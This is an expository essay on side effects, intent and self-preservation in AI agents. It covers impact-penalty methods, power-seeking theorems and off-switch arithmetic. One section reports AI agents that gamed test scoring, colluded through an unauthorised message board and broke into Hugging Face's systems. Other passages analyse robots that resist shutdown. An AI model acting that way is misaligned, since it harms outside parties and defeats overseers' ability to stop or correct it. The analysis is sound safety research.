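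Müller and Cannon's objection starts with an ambiguous word, but it too leaves open a factual question, which is whether a machine flexible enough to think of bribing its opponent and protecting its power supply will tend to give up a bad final goal when it reflects. Researchers could look for evidence by training pairs of systems towards opposite aims and checking whether the aims converge as the systems become more capable. If the aims stayed apart, that would support Häggström. If they converged, researchers would still have to rule out that both systems had learned the same values from their training data. Such an experiment might show whether capable machines behave as if they had found the same moral truths, but it could not show whether objective moral truths exist.

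The dispute over the instrumentality thesis is partly about what to build. One designer might want a coffee robot that delivers whatever people order, while another wants a robot that can refuse. Even if they agree to call both robots intelligent, they will still disagree about which one to put in the office.

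## Side effects and why stated goals omit them

A robot that refuses to deliver a laxative may still knock over a vase while fetching coffee. The broken vase is a side effect because it is neither the robot's goal nor a means of getting the coffee. Other results are harder to classify, because an agent may dislike a result that was part of its plan, or may have known that a result outside its plan was certain to happen.

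### Side effects, means and foreseen results

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. The agent intended it if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. The destruction of Alice's car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it, because he would still want to light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

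The test also identifies means. Another of their examples is a robot that fetches coffee by getting beans, operating the espresso machine and resisting being switched off. The robot intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if they were going to be in the machine anyway. Suppose it also smashes a locked glass door to get into the kitchen. Breaking the door is a means, because the robot wouldn't need to do it if the door were going to break anyway. Breaking the vase is a side effect, because even if the vase were going to break anyway, no other route would be as good as the one that leads past it.

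An agent can also have several reasons for acting, none sufficient alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her tax, but she would keep the money if she gained only one of these. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would together make another action just as good. This set contains her three reasons but not the newsletter.

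Criminal law is stricter about side effects. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws mainly on English law to define several kinds of intent. An agent directly intends a result if it has a choice, can observe the result, can foresee causing it, and aims at it. The agent also directly intends anything necessary to achieve that result. For example, an English court found that a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

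Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain to follow from its action or from the result it aims for. In Ashton's example, someone puts an unreliable bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. The bomb may not go off, but he obliquely intends the passengers' deaths because they are almost certain if his plan succeeds. Now suppose the coffee machine works half the time and floods the kitchen whenever it works. A robot that knows this and turns on the machine to make coffee obliquely intends the flood, even though the chance of a flood is only 50%.

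Ward and colleagues would call the same flood unintended. The two accounts are compatible, since theirs explains why the agent acted, while oblique intent helps courts decide what to blame the agent for. However, one clause in Ashton's definition of direct intent blurs the distinction between aims and side effects. It counts a result as an aim if the agent expected another available option to be less likely to cause it. Read literally, this would make the broken vase one of the robot's aims, because the robot could have gone another way. Ashton defends the clause as reflecting how courts infer purpose from conduct, but advises using it with care. Ward and colleagues' test separates aims from side effects more clearly.

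| Result | Would the robot act differently if this were going to happen anyway? | Does the robot foresee it? | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee on the desk | Yes | Yes | Goal |
| Smashed glass door | Yes | Yes | Means |
| Broken vase in plain view | No | Yes | Foreseen side effect |
| Flood from a hidden crack in a pipe | No | No | Unforeseen side effect |

Researchers can sometimes apply the test to real systems by making an outcome certain and watching what changes. When they put the coin right in front of the CoinRun agent, it continued to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. But the method can mislead. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence probably made the request look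 more dangerous, but a naive application of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

### What an order leaves unsaid

Someone who asks for a coffee doesn't usually add instructions about vases, wet floors or other people's cups. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which economists have long known to be incomplete. People drafting a contract make mistakes, can't enforce some terms, and would need too much time to think through every case. Contracts work anyway because laws and customs fill the gaps, and people know how to apply them. The paper proposes research on machines that could fill gaps in their reward functions the same way.

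Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 10 points and each step subtracts 1. The short route takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, and the long route takes 6 steps and breaks nothing.

short route: 10 − 4 = 6

long route: 10 − 6 = 4

The robot takes the short route. The vase may be worth far more to its owner than two steps, but its value isn't in the calculation, so the robot would break it to save even half a step. If the designer adds a penalty *p* for breaking the vase, the short route scores 6 − *p*, and the robot takes the long route when *p* is greater than 2.

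Because of what it learned in training, a language model may avoid some kinds of harm that its task doesn't mention. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests this by giving models a task in which they can avoid killing animals only by using more fuel. The task's objectives don't mention this harm, so researchers have to measure how much extra fuel a model will use to avoid it.

### How optimisation uses up what nobody mentioned

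The robot broke the vase because the vase happened to be in its way. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that optimisation can also systematically reduce things the stated goal doesn't mention, because those things use resources that could serve the goal.

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The person gives a robot a proxy, an objective that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot improves the world step by step according to this proxy and stops only if it can do no better.

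Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

For example, suppose an office robot works ten hours a day, spending *c* hours delivering coffee and *d* hours cleaning the kitchen. The office values this work at √*c* + √*d*, so each extra hour of either job adds less value than the one before. The robot's objective includes only coffee delivery.

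| Hours on coffee | Hours on cleaning | Value to the office |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

At first the office benefits, because it had too little coffee. After the fifth hour, each extra hour spent making coffee is worth less than the cleaning it replaces, but the robot continues until nobody cleans the kitchen. Someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the objective was good.

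In this example the loss stops when cleaning reaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which there is no such limit. For every level of value *u*, however low, the set of possible states of the world worth at least *u* to the person must be compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. If this condition holds, then whichever attributes the proxy leaves out, optimising it will eventually bring the person's value down to any given *u* or below, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the condition fails, a robot could optimise some incomplete proxy without this result.

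"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy includes, the total value to the designer eventually falls below where it started.

The theorem applies only when more of each attribute mentioned in the goal is always better and the robot never stops optimising. A robot told to put one cup of coffee on one desk seems to have nothing more to gain after the delivery. It may break a vase on the way, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to ruin the office. The result is more worrying for open-ended objectives, such as maximising revenue or clicks.

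Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to require the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard, because the set of attributes to protect is large and unknown. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective to mention whatever currently matters most. They show that this can guarantee an improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than the person can react.

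Listing acceptable outcomes in advance would also be difficult. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that it can take a great deal of information to pick out even one safe outcome, and that a single outcome isn't enough because it may be unattainable. If each safe outcome has a one in four chance of being attainable, an agent would have to try about four, on average, to find one it can attain.

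### Penalising impact

A designer could add a penalty for the vase, but would then need others for the plants, the laptops and everything else in the office. An impact measure is meant to replace this list with one general penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

*r* − β × *d*(*s*; *s*′),

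where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures how far apart they are, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty's weight matters because many tasks require irreversible changes, such as grinding beans to make fresh coffee. Suppose the measure penalises grinding beans and breaking a vase equally. With a penalty of 1 for each, the short route scores 6 − 2 = 4 and the long route 4 − 1 = 3, so the robot still breaks the vase. With a penalty of 3, the short route scores 0 and the long route 1, so the robot takes the long route and makes coffee without breaking the vase. With a penalty of 5, the long route scores −1, and the robot does better by staying where it is. Only penalties between 2 and 4 produce both a coffee and an intact vase.

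An obvious way to measure *d* is to ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that has broken one has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0),

where the sum runs over all possible states *x*, |S| is the number of them, and R(*s*; *x*) is how easily the agent can reach *x* from *s*. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

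A room has two places for the robot to stand and two vases, each intact or broken, which makes eight states. While both vases are intact, the robot can reach all eight. After it breaks one, it can no longer reach four of them, so *d* is 4/8, or 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach six, so *d* rises to 6/8, or 0.75.

In attainable utility preservation, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions that have nothing to do with the task. For each action *a*, the agent receives

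R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(*s*, ∅),

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect to collect in future under auxiliary function *i*, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose one auxiliary function rewards keeping a vase on display and another rewards standing by the window, and each is worth 5 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the first to 0 and leaves the second at 5. The penalty is then λ × 5/10, so any λ above 4 makes it greater than 2, enough to send the coffee robot the long way round.

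Turner and colleagues reasoned that very different goals often depend on the same things. For example, paint on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, which may include the goal the designers should have specified. An agent that stays able to achieve many goals will therefore probably stay able to achieve that one.

Both groups tested their measures in gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. Turner and colleagues used five. In one, an agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner on its way to a goal, and in another it could bump into a person. An ordinary learning agent caused the side effect in three of the five. An agent using relative reachability, in the form Turner and colleagues tested, failed in two. The full version of attainable utility preservation passed all five, even though its auxiliary rewards were random. Turner and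 colleagues usually used 30 of these rewards but found that five could be enough.

These early demonstrations used worlds with very few objects. Krakovna and colleagues note that calculating relative reachability exactly, which means comparing all pairs of states, is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with language models that could do each other favours, some of which harmed an absent team. Penalising this harm reduced the proportion of these favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted only 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%. This simple penalty has a much milder form of the drawback of the coffee robot's penalty of 5, since it prevents some damage by preventing some of the work. Automatic feedback about errors caused by an earlier favour seemed to help agents find safer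 ways of doing favours without granting fewer of them.

### How the baseline goes wrong

An impact measure needs a baseline, and the obvious choice is the state of the world when the agent starts. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and the dish isn't in its way. Agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it, which is an irreversible change. An agent with no penalty usually left it alone. The same baseline would give the office robot a reason to take the last biscuit from a colleague who was about to eat it.

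To avoid this interference, one can compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer has a reason to prevent it. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo the result it was supposed to achieve. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, the intact vase continued to count as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. A coffee robot with this baseline might deliver a cup and then pour it down the sink.

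A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is then penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by reversing the rescue. The comparison has to include future effects, or it would miss delayed ones, such as when the agent puts a vase on a belt that will later drop it. Both groups obtained their best results with this baseline, but Krakovna and colleagues describe a case where it fails. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Since the crash would spill any coffee in the car, the agent isn't penalized for spilling it while driving safely.

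Turner and colleagues point out that each choice of baseline rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. For example, a designer who uses the starting state as the baseline assumes that the world is already well arranged, which is true of a vase on a shelf but not of one about to fall off a conveyor belt. The agent doesn't need to know what people value, but the designer has made a guess about it by choosing the baseline.

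Distance from a baseline is also different from loss. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare how well the person does with how well they would have done without any optimisation. Rescuing a vase can count as a large impact on the first comparison and still be an improvement on the second. Attainable utility preservation even penalises an agent for becoming better able to pursue the auxiliary goals. It does so because agents penalised only for reductions in this ability had an incentive to avoid being switched off, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalising increases can also get in the way of desirable changes.

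### Counting effects without judging them

Turner and colleagues claim that their agents avoid side effects "*without* specification of what counts as a side effect", and Turner repeats the claim in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). If the claim holds in general, a definition of AI could require machines to have few side effects without judging whether any goal or result is good.

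The claim is true of what the agents were given, since nobody told them to protect the crate. But the researchers had chosen one bad effect for each room and recorded a hidden penalty of 2 points whenever an agent caused it. They had also removed most of the changes that don't matter by building gridworlds that contained a crate and a person but no dust, warm air or worn carpet.

Suppose one office robot shreds a blank sheet of paper and another shreds the only signed copy of a contract. A measure that gives every state the same weight would probably score the two about the same, but the second is worse because of what the contract means to people. Krakovna and colleagues accept that people care about being able to reach some states much more than others, and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues expect auxiliary goals related to the task, such as handling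 vases or cleaning, to work well in more realistic settings. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) likewise assumes that the designer provides the auxiliary goals. All of these approaches use information about what matters, even if nobody writes out a list of forbidden effects.

It may be possible to measure how much a machine changes the world without deciding which changes are bad, but critics of goal-based definitions want machines to avoid bad changes, not change in general. If a definition counted every change equally, the coffee robot would score worse for using up beans and warming the air, and a robot that did nothing would score best. Mitchell's appeal to common sense still requires a judgement about which effects are bad, because the common sense in question is knowing which effects people mind.

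Recent tests of office agents judge side effects by a more practical standard, whether the user permitted them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and counts a side effect as collateral damage if it lies outside what the user authorised. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs where the agent achieved the requested goal. It was most likely when instructions were ambiguous, but the average was still 8.4% on tasks where the instructions were clear and the difficulty lay in how the task was set up. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for completing a task while causing unintended harm, and warns that users may miss the harm because the task appears to have gone well.

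Permission is easier to check than goodness, because a tester can write down what the user allowed and compare it with what changed. But permission is still a judgement about what the agent may do, and it depends on who gives it. The employee who orders a laxative for a rival has authorised the delivery, and someone who doesn't care about the firm next door might authorise a flood in its kitchen.

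A side-effect clause therefore brings desirability at least partly back into the definition, because someone has to decide which effects count, how much each one counts and whose permission matters. The clause still doesn't require anyone to decide whether coffee is worth fetching, and people will usually agree that a robot shouldn't break a vase to save two steps.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

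In July 2026, AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their ability to find and exploit security flaws. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes the incident, using reports by OpenAI and METR. The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed environment, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and around 700 eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

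Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and began looking for ways around the automated scoring, a case of specification gaming. They did not originally aim to attack the company. The Decoder's earlier *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the test. On either account, the break-in was a means to an end. If the test had been certain to accept their answers anyway, the agents would have had no use for the break-in, just as a robot has no use for smashing a glass door that is going to break anyway. The message board was also a means, which the agents used to share tools and divide up the work.

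The clearest side effect happened inside OpenAI. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, so many agents used one internal service that it failed, and OpenAI had to rebuild it in early July. The failure hindered the agents, which had been leaving each other messages through the service and had to find another way after the rebuild. The agents also obtained secret keys, which exposed some of OpenAI's internal data to the public internet. Getting the keys was presumably a means, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that exposing the data helped them, so the exposure was probably a side effect.

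The cost to Hugging Face of dealing with the break-in was also a side effect, because it didn't improve the agents' scores. Under Ashton's definition, the agents obliquely intended this cost if they considered it almost certain to follow, but it isn't clear that they did.

Some agents are harder to classify. OpenAI listed "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes, and many agents worked on tasks that other agents had assigned. For such an agent, completing its part of the attack may have become a goal in its own right, even though the attack was a means for the group. Some agents objected on ethical grounds, and others carried on in their place.

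The evidence about the agents' aims has limits. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and restricted it to the week of the attack. METR also used AI models to help analyse what the agents had written, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis.

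If the break-in was a means, a definition that required machines to limit their side effects would cover the failed service and the exposed data but not the break-in. An impact measure could cover all three because it compares states of the world, regardless of the agent's reasons, but only if its designers had included the computers of a company outside the test. A better rule for preventing such incidents would refer to harm to others, whether as a means or a side effect, or to acting without permission.

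## Self-preservation as a means to other goals

Critics of goal-based definitions often cite machines that resist being switched off. The idea goes back to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their own existence, almost regardless of their goals. Russell explains why in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Death isn't bad in itself for this robot, but "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead".

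If Omohundro is right, a superintelligent machine would find some way to disable its off-switch. Russell makes this point in response to Alan Turing, who in a 1951 radio address imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

Omohundro called self-preservation a "basic drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an urge that the machine feels. People have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims. Bostrom instead uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His examples include staying in operation, acquiring resources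 and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

### The argument and its arithmetic

The argument holds only if the goal depends on the robot still running, the robot can foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it, and nothing else the robot values outweighs what it gains by preventing the shutdown.

Bostrom limits the argument to final goals that extend some way into the future. A robot that has to keep fresh coffee on a desk all week can do more for its goal if it is still running on Friday. If its only task was to deliver one cup, staying on after the delivery achieves nothing more.

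Many machines can't foresee a shutdown. A thermostat stops heating the room when someone unplugs it, but it has no way to represent the plug or protect it. The Go programs that Müller and Cannon describe can't foresee a shutdown either. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising what would help them achieve their goals, so more machines should be able to foresee a shutdown as they become more capable.

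Suppose a delivery is worth 1 to the robot, and there is a 0.3 chance that a technician will switch it off on the way. It can prevent this by covering the switch, which takes time and costs 0.1. The expected utilities are

leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

cover the switch: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

The robot covers the switch. If *p* is the probability of a shutdown that would stop the delivery, *V* is the value of the delivery and *c* is the value given up to prevent the shutdown for certain, the robot does better by preventing it whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. Nobody has given the robot a wish to survive, and the calculation assigns no value to being on. The robot covers the switch to make the delivery more likely, which is also why it goes to the café downstairs when the coffee machine on its own floor is unreliable.

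### When the robot has no reason to resist

Changing one number at a time shows how easily the result can be reversed.

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Cover the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Covering the switch costs 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The robot is nearly there, and the chance of shutdown is only 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| A second robot would finish the delivery nine times in ten | 0.97 | 0.90 |
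| The robot gets full credit for the delivery if someone switches it off | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Resisting the technician can lower the robot's utility through anything its utility function counts. If its designers gave weight to the technician's wishes, ignoring them would lower it. This is the most direct way to prevent resistance, but the designers have to choose a large enough weight, and a more valuable task would need a larger one.

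The second robot matters because the first one's only goal is to get the coffee delivered, no matter who brings it. Bostrom similarly argues that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as some agent with the same goal carries on. He therefore considers it more fundamental for an agent to preserve its final goals than to survive. For example, METR's investigation found that some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face gave up their own working environments to pass information to others.

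In the last row, the designers make the robot indifferent to shutdown by giving it the same credit whether it delivers the coffee or someone switches it off. If shutdown earned only 0.5, leaving the switch alone would be worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the robot would still cover the switch. If shutdown earned 1.2, the robot would do best by getting someone to switch it off before it had delivered anything. Any credit between 2/3 and 1 avoids both problems here, but only because covering the switch carries a penalty. Without that penalty, the credit would have to be exactly 1. Russell prefers to make the robot uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to let them switch it off.

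### Why self-preservation is not a side effect

By Ward and colleagues' test, covering the switch is a means of staying on, because the robot would have no reason to cover it if it were certain to stay on anyway. Without that test, one might call the covered switch a side effect of fetching coffee, since nobody asked for it.

A machine's efforts to preserve itself can also have side effects. Suppose the robot locks the cupboard that contains the switch, and the cupboard also contains the first-aid kit. A colleague who cuts her finger can't get a plaster. This is a side effect, because the robot would lock the cupboard even if doing so made no difference to her. But the robot intends to stop the technician from switching it off. Under a definition that required machines to limit their side effects, the colleague's lack of a plaster would count against the robot, but the technician's inability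 to reach the switch would not.

The better objection to goal-based definitions is therefore that they don't restrict the instrumental goals a machine adopts. The objection that they ignore "side effects such as self-preservation" is mistaken. The problem is closer to the complaint about unintended goals, because the woman at the desk wanted coffee and nobody wanted a robot that guards its switch. However, that complaint is usually about final goals, and the robot's final goal is the intended one.

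The corrected objection has some merit. Under a definition that rates machines by how well they achieve their goals, the robot that covers its switch scores higher, 0.9 against 0.7. But this doesn't show that the definition is wrong about intelligence, because it takes intelligence to notice that a technician is about to cut the power and work out how to stop him. So the example supports Russell's case against building such machines more than it supports Wright and Sparks.

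The objection also shouldn't apply to all self-preservation. Designers want an office robot to recharge its battery, keep away from the stairs and perhaps sound an alarm if a thief tries to switch it off and carry it away. Critics worry about a robot that resists someone entitled to stop it, so a rule against this would have to specify who is entitled.

### How many goals favour staying on

The calculation covers one robot with one known goal, whereas Bostrom's claim is about a wide range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated this claim precisely enough to prove a version of it. They use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states and actions and a fixed probability of moving from one state to another after each action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other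 policy earns more reward.

Suppose the robot can either let a technician switch it off permanently or roll away and settle in the kitchen, in the corridor or by the window. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited time, so only its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four possible final states. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the other three states has it in the remaining 18. Avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal for three-quarters of these reward functions, although none of them was designed to favour survival.

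The proof relies on a symmetry. If a reward function makes being off the best outcome, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for being in the kitchen produces one that makes the kitchen best. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so at least as many favour staying on. The general theorem requires the options that follow one action to contain a copy of the options that follow the other, meaning that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the guaranteed share from a half to three-quarters for a small example with four possible final states. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man, in the video game, to die immediately.

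Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Roughly, they measure a state's power as the best result the agent can obtain from it, averaged over many reward functions. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay there or move permanently to one other state, the power rises to 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Staying switched on usually gives the agent more power than being off because it keeps more options available.

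The same count shows that the robot will usually not settle in the kitchen, because the kitchen also has the highest reward in only 6 of the 24 cases. But the robot can still pass through the kitchen on its way to the window, whereas shutdown is irreversible. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid entering shutdown at all, while they may enter any one part of a room but tend not to stay there.

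The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can observe the whole state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the state, and that even very good learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, and a later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theory to learned policies.

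A more serious limit for prediction is that "most reward functions" counts each rearrangement once, and people don't choose reward functions at random. An office manager who wants the robot off at five o'clock can give that state the highest reward, and the optimal robot will then let the technician switch it off. Three-quarters is therefore not the probability that a real robot would resist. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

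*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but argues that the claim may not be very useful for prediction, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. It finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

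### Gallow's criticism

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help with many goals, but earning it may take more time than it is worth. In the calculation, avoiding shutdown is always worth 0.3 to the robot, but the robot has no reason to cover the switch when doing so has a downside of 0.4. Gallow accepts that many of the things on Bostrom's list would be useful to have, but says this doesn't show that agents are likely to pursue them. An agent that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by hoarding resources first.

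The idea that survival "promotes" an agent's goals raises a related problem. Bostrom speaks of increasing the chances that a goal will be realised. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that reasoning like his needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and examines whether the existing accounts can support the conclusion that such agents would be dangerous.

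To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Each way the world could turn out gets a random degree of desirability, with no outcome favoured in advance. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. For example, Sia has an even chance of preferring shutdown to staying in the kitchen for good. With three acts available, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given one.

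This is consistent with the three-quarters figure in the earlier example, where the robot could still choose among three places after avoiding shutdown. Gallow finds the same bias. Suppose Sia can take a prize now or wait and choose among others later. The first prize has an even chance of being better than any particular later prize, but a much smaller chance of being better than all of them, so Sia will probably wait.

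Gallow argues that a bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. Playing keeps more choices available, because Sia gets the same choice again if it survives. Suppose there are at most three rounds. Sia could take the safe option at the first, second or third opportunity, or play all three rounds. If these four plans are equally likely, there is a 75% chance that Sia plays at least once and about a 22% chance that it dies.

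Besides the bias towards more choices, Gallow finds biases towards acts that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's desires. The last bias supports Bostrom's claim about goal preservation, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

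Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, with "some grains of truth". This is a strong criticism of predictions about machines whose goals are completely unknown, but a weaker one of predictions about the coffee robot, because people know roughly what it is for. Gallow himself thinks it is fair to doubt that a machine trained for a task would have randomly selected desires, but sets the doubt aside for the sake of argument. Knowing a machine's goal can lead people to expect more or less resistance to shutdown, since a machine that maximises revenue indefinitely has more reason to stay on than one that delivers milk.

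The machine's situation also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think instrumental convergence makes it harder to keep powerful AI systems aligned with human values, but they concede that researchers are still investigating exactly how strong it is. They add that it could be stronger in a hostile environment, where people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones. In the calculation, such an environment would raise the chance of shutdown. If that chance rose from 0.3 to 0.8, covering the switch would be worthwhile even with a penalty of 0.4, because the robot's expected value would be 0.6 instead of 0.2.

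### An agent that seeks its own destruction

Whether an agent avoids shutdown can also depend on a choice that seems unrelated to survival. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied this in AIXI, the theoretical agent that would score highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, and in a related agent that already knows how its environment works. In their model, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next can add up to less than 1. They interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more.

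A dead agent receives no more reward, and Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in Legg and Hutter's measure, no outcome is worse than death, so an agent that knows its environment will never choose an act that is certain to kill it if another act would earn it any reward. If all rewards are negative, the agent chooses death as soon as it can, because zero is the highest reward available.

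Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.8 each turn for fetching coffee, or 0.3 for standing idle. Subtracting the same number from both rewards can change whether it acts to avoid death.

| Amount subtracted | Fetching coffee | Standing idle | Death | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | Coffee |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | Coffee, but death is better than standing idle |
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | Death |

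In all three rows the robot prefers fetching coffee to standing idle by the same margin. In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, provided that the model includes death as a state and its reward shifts by the same constant. Here the value of death stays at zero because the agent's model has no such state. So a designer who treats the range of rewards as a convention may unknowingly decide whether the agent will protect itself.

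Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. A designer could build an agent that would destroy itself as soon as it was able to, and therefore before it became dangerously intelligent. But they recognise that such an agent would also be a risk, because a robot that seeks its own destruction might, for example, set fire to the kitchen.

They also found that AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, assigns a lower probability to dying the longer it survives, because it can observe evidence that it is safe but can never observe its own death. Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to the kitchen floor being safe and to each crossing having a 10% chance of destroying it. After 20 successful crossings, the probability it assigns to the dangerous floor has fallen to about 11%, even if the floor really is dangerous. An agent that learns only from its own experience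 may therefore badly underestimate the risk of shutdown, contrary to the premise that the agent can foresee it. A language model doesn't depend on its own experience in this way, since people can tell it that they are about to replace it.

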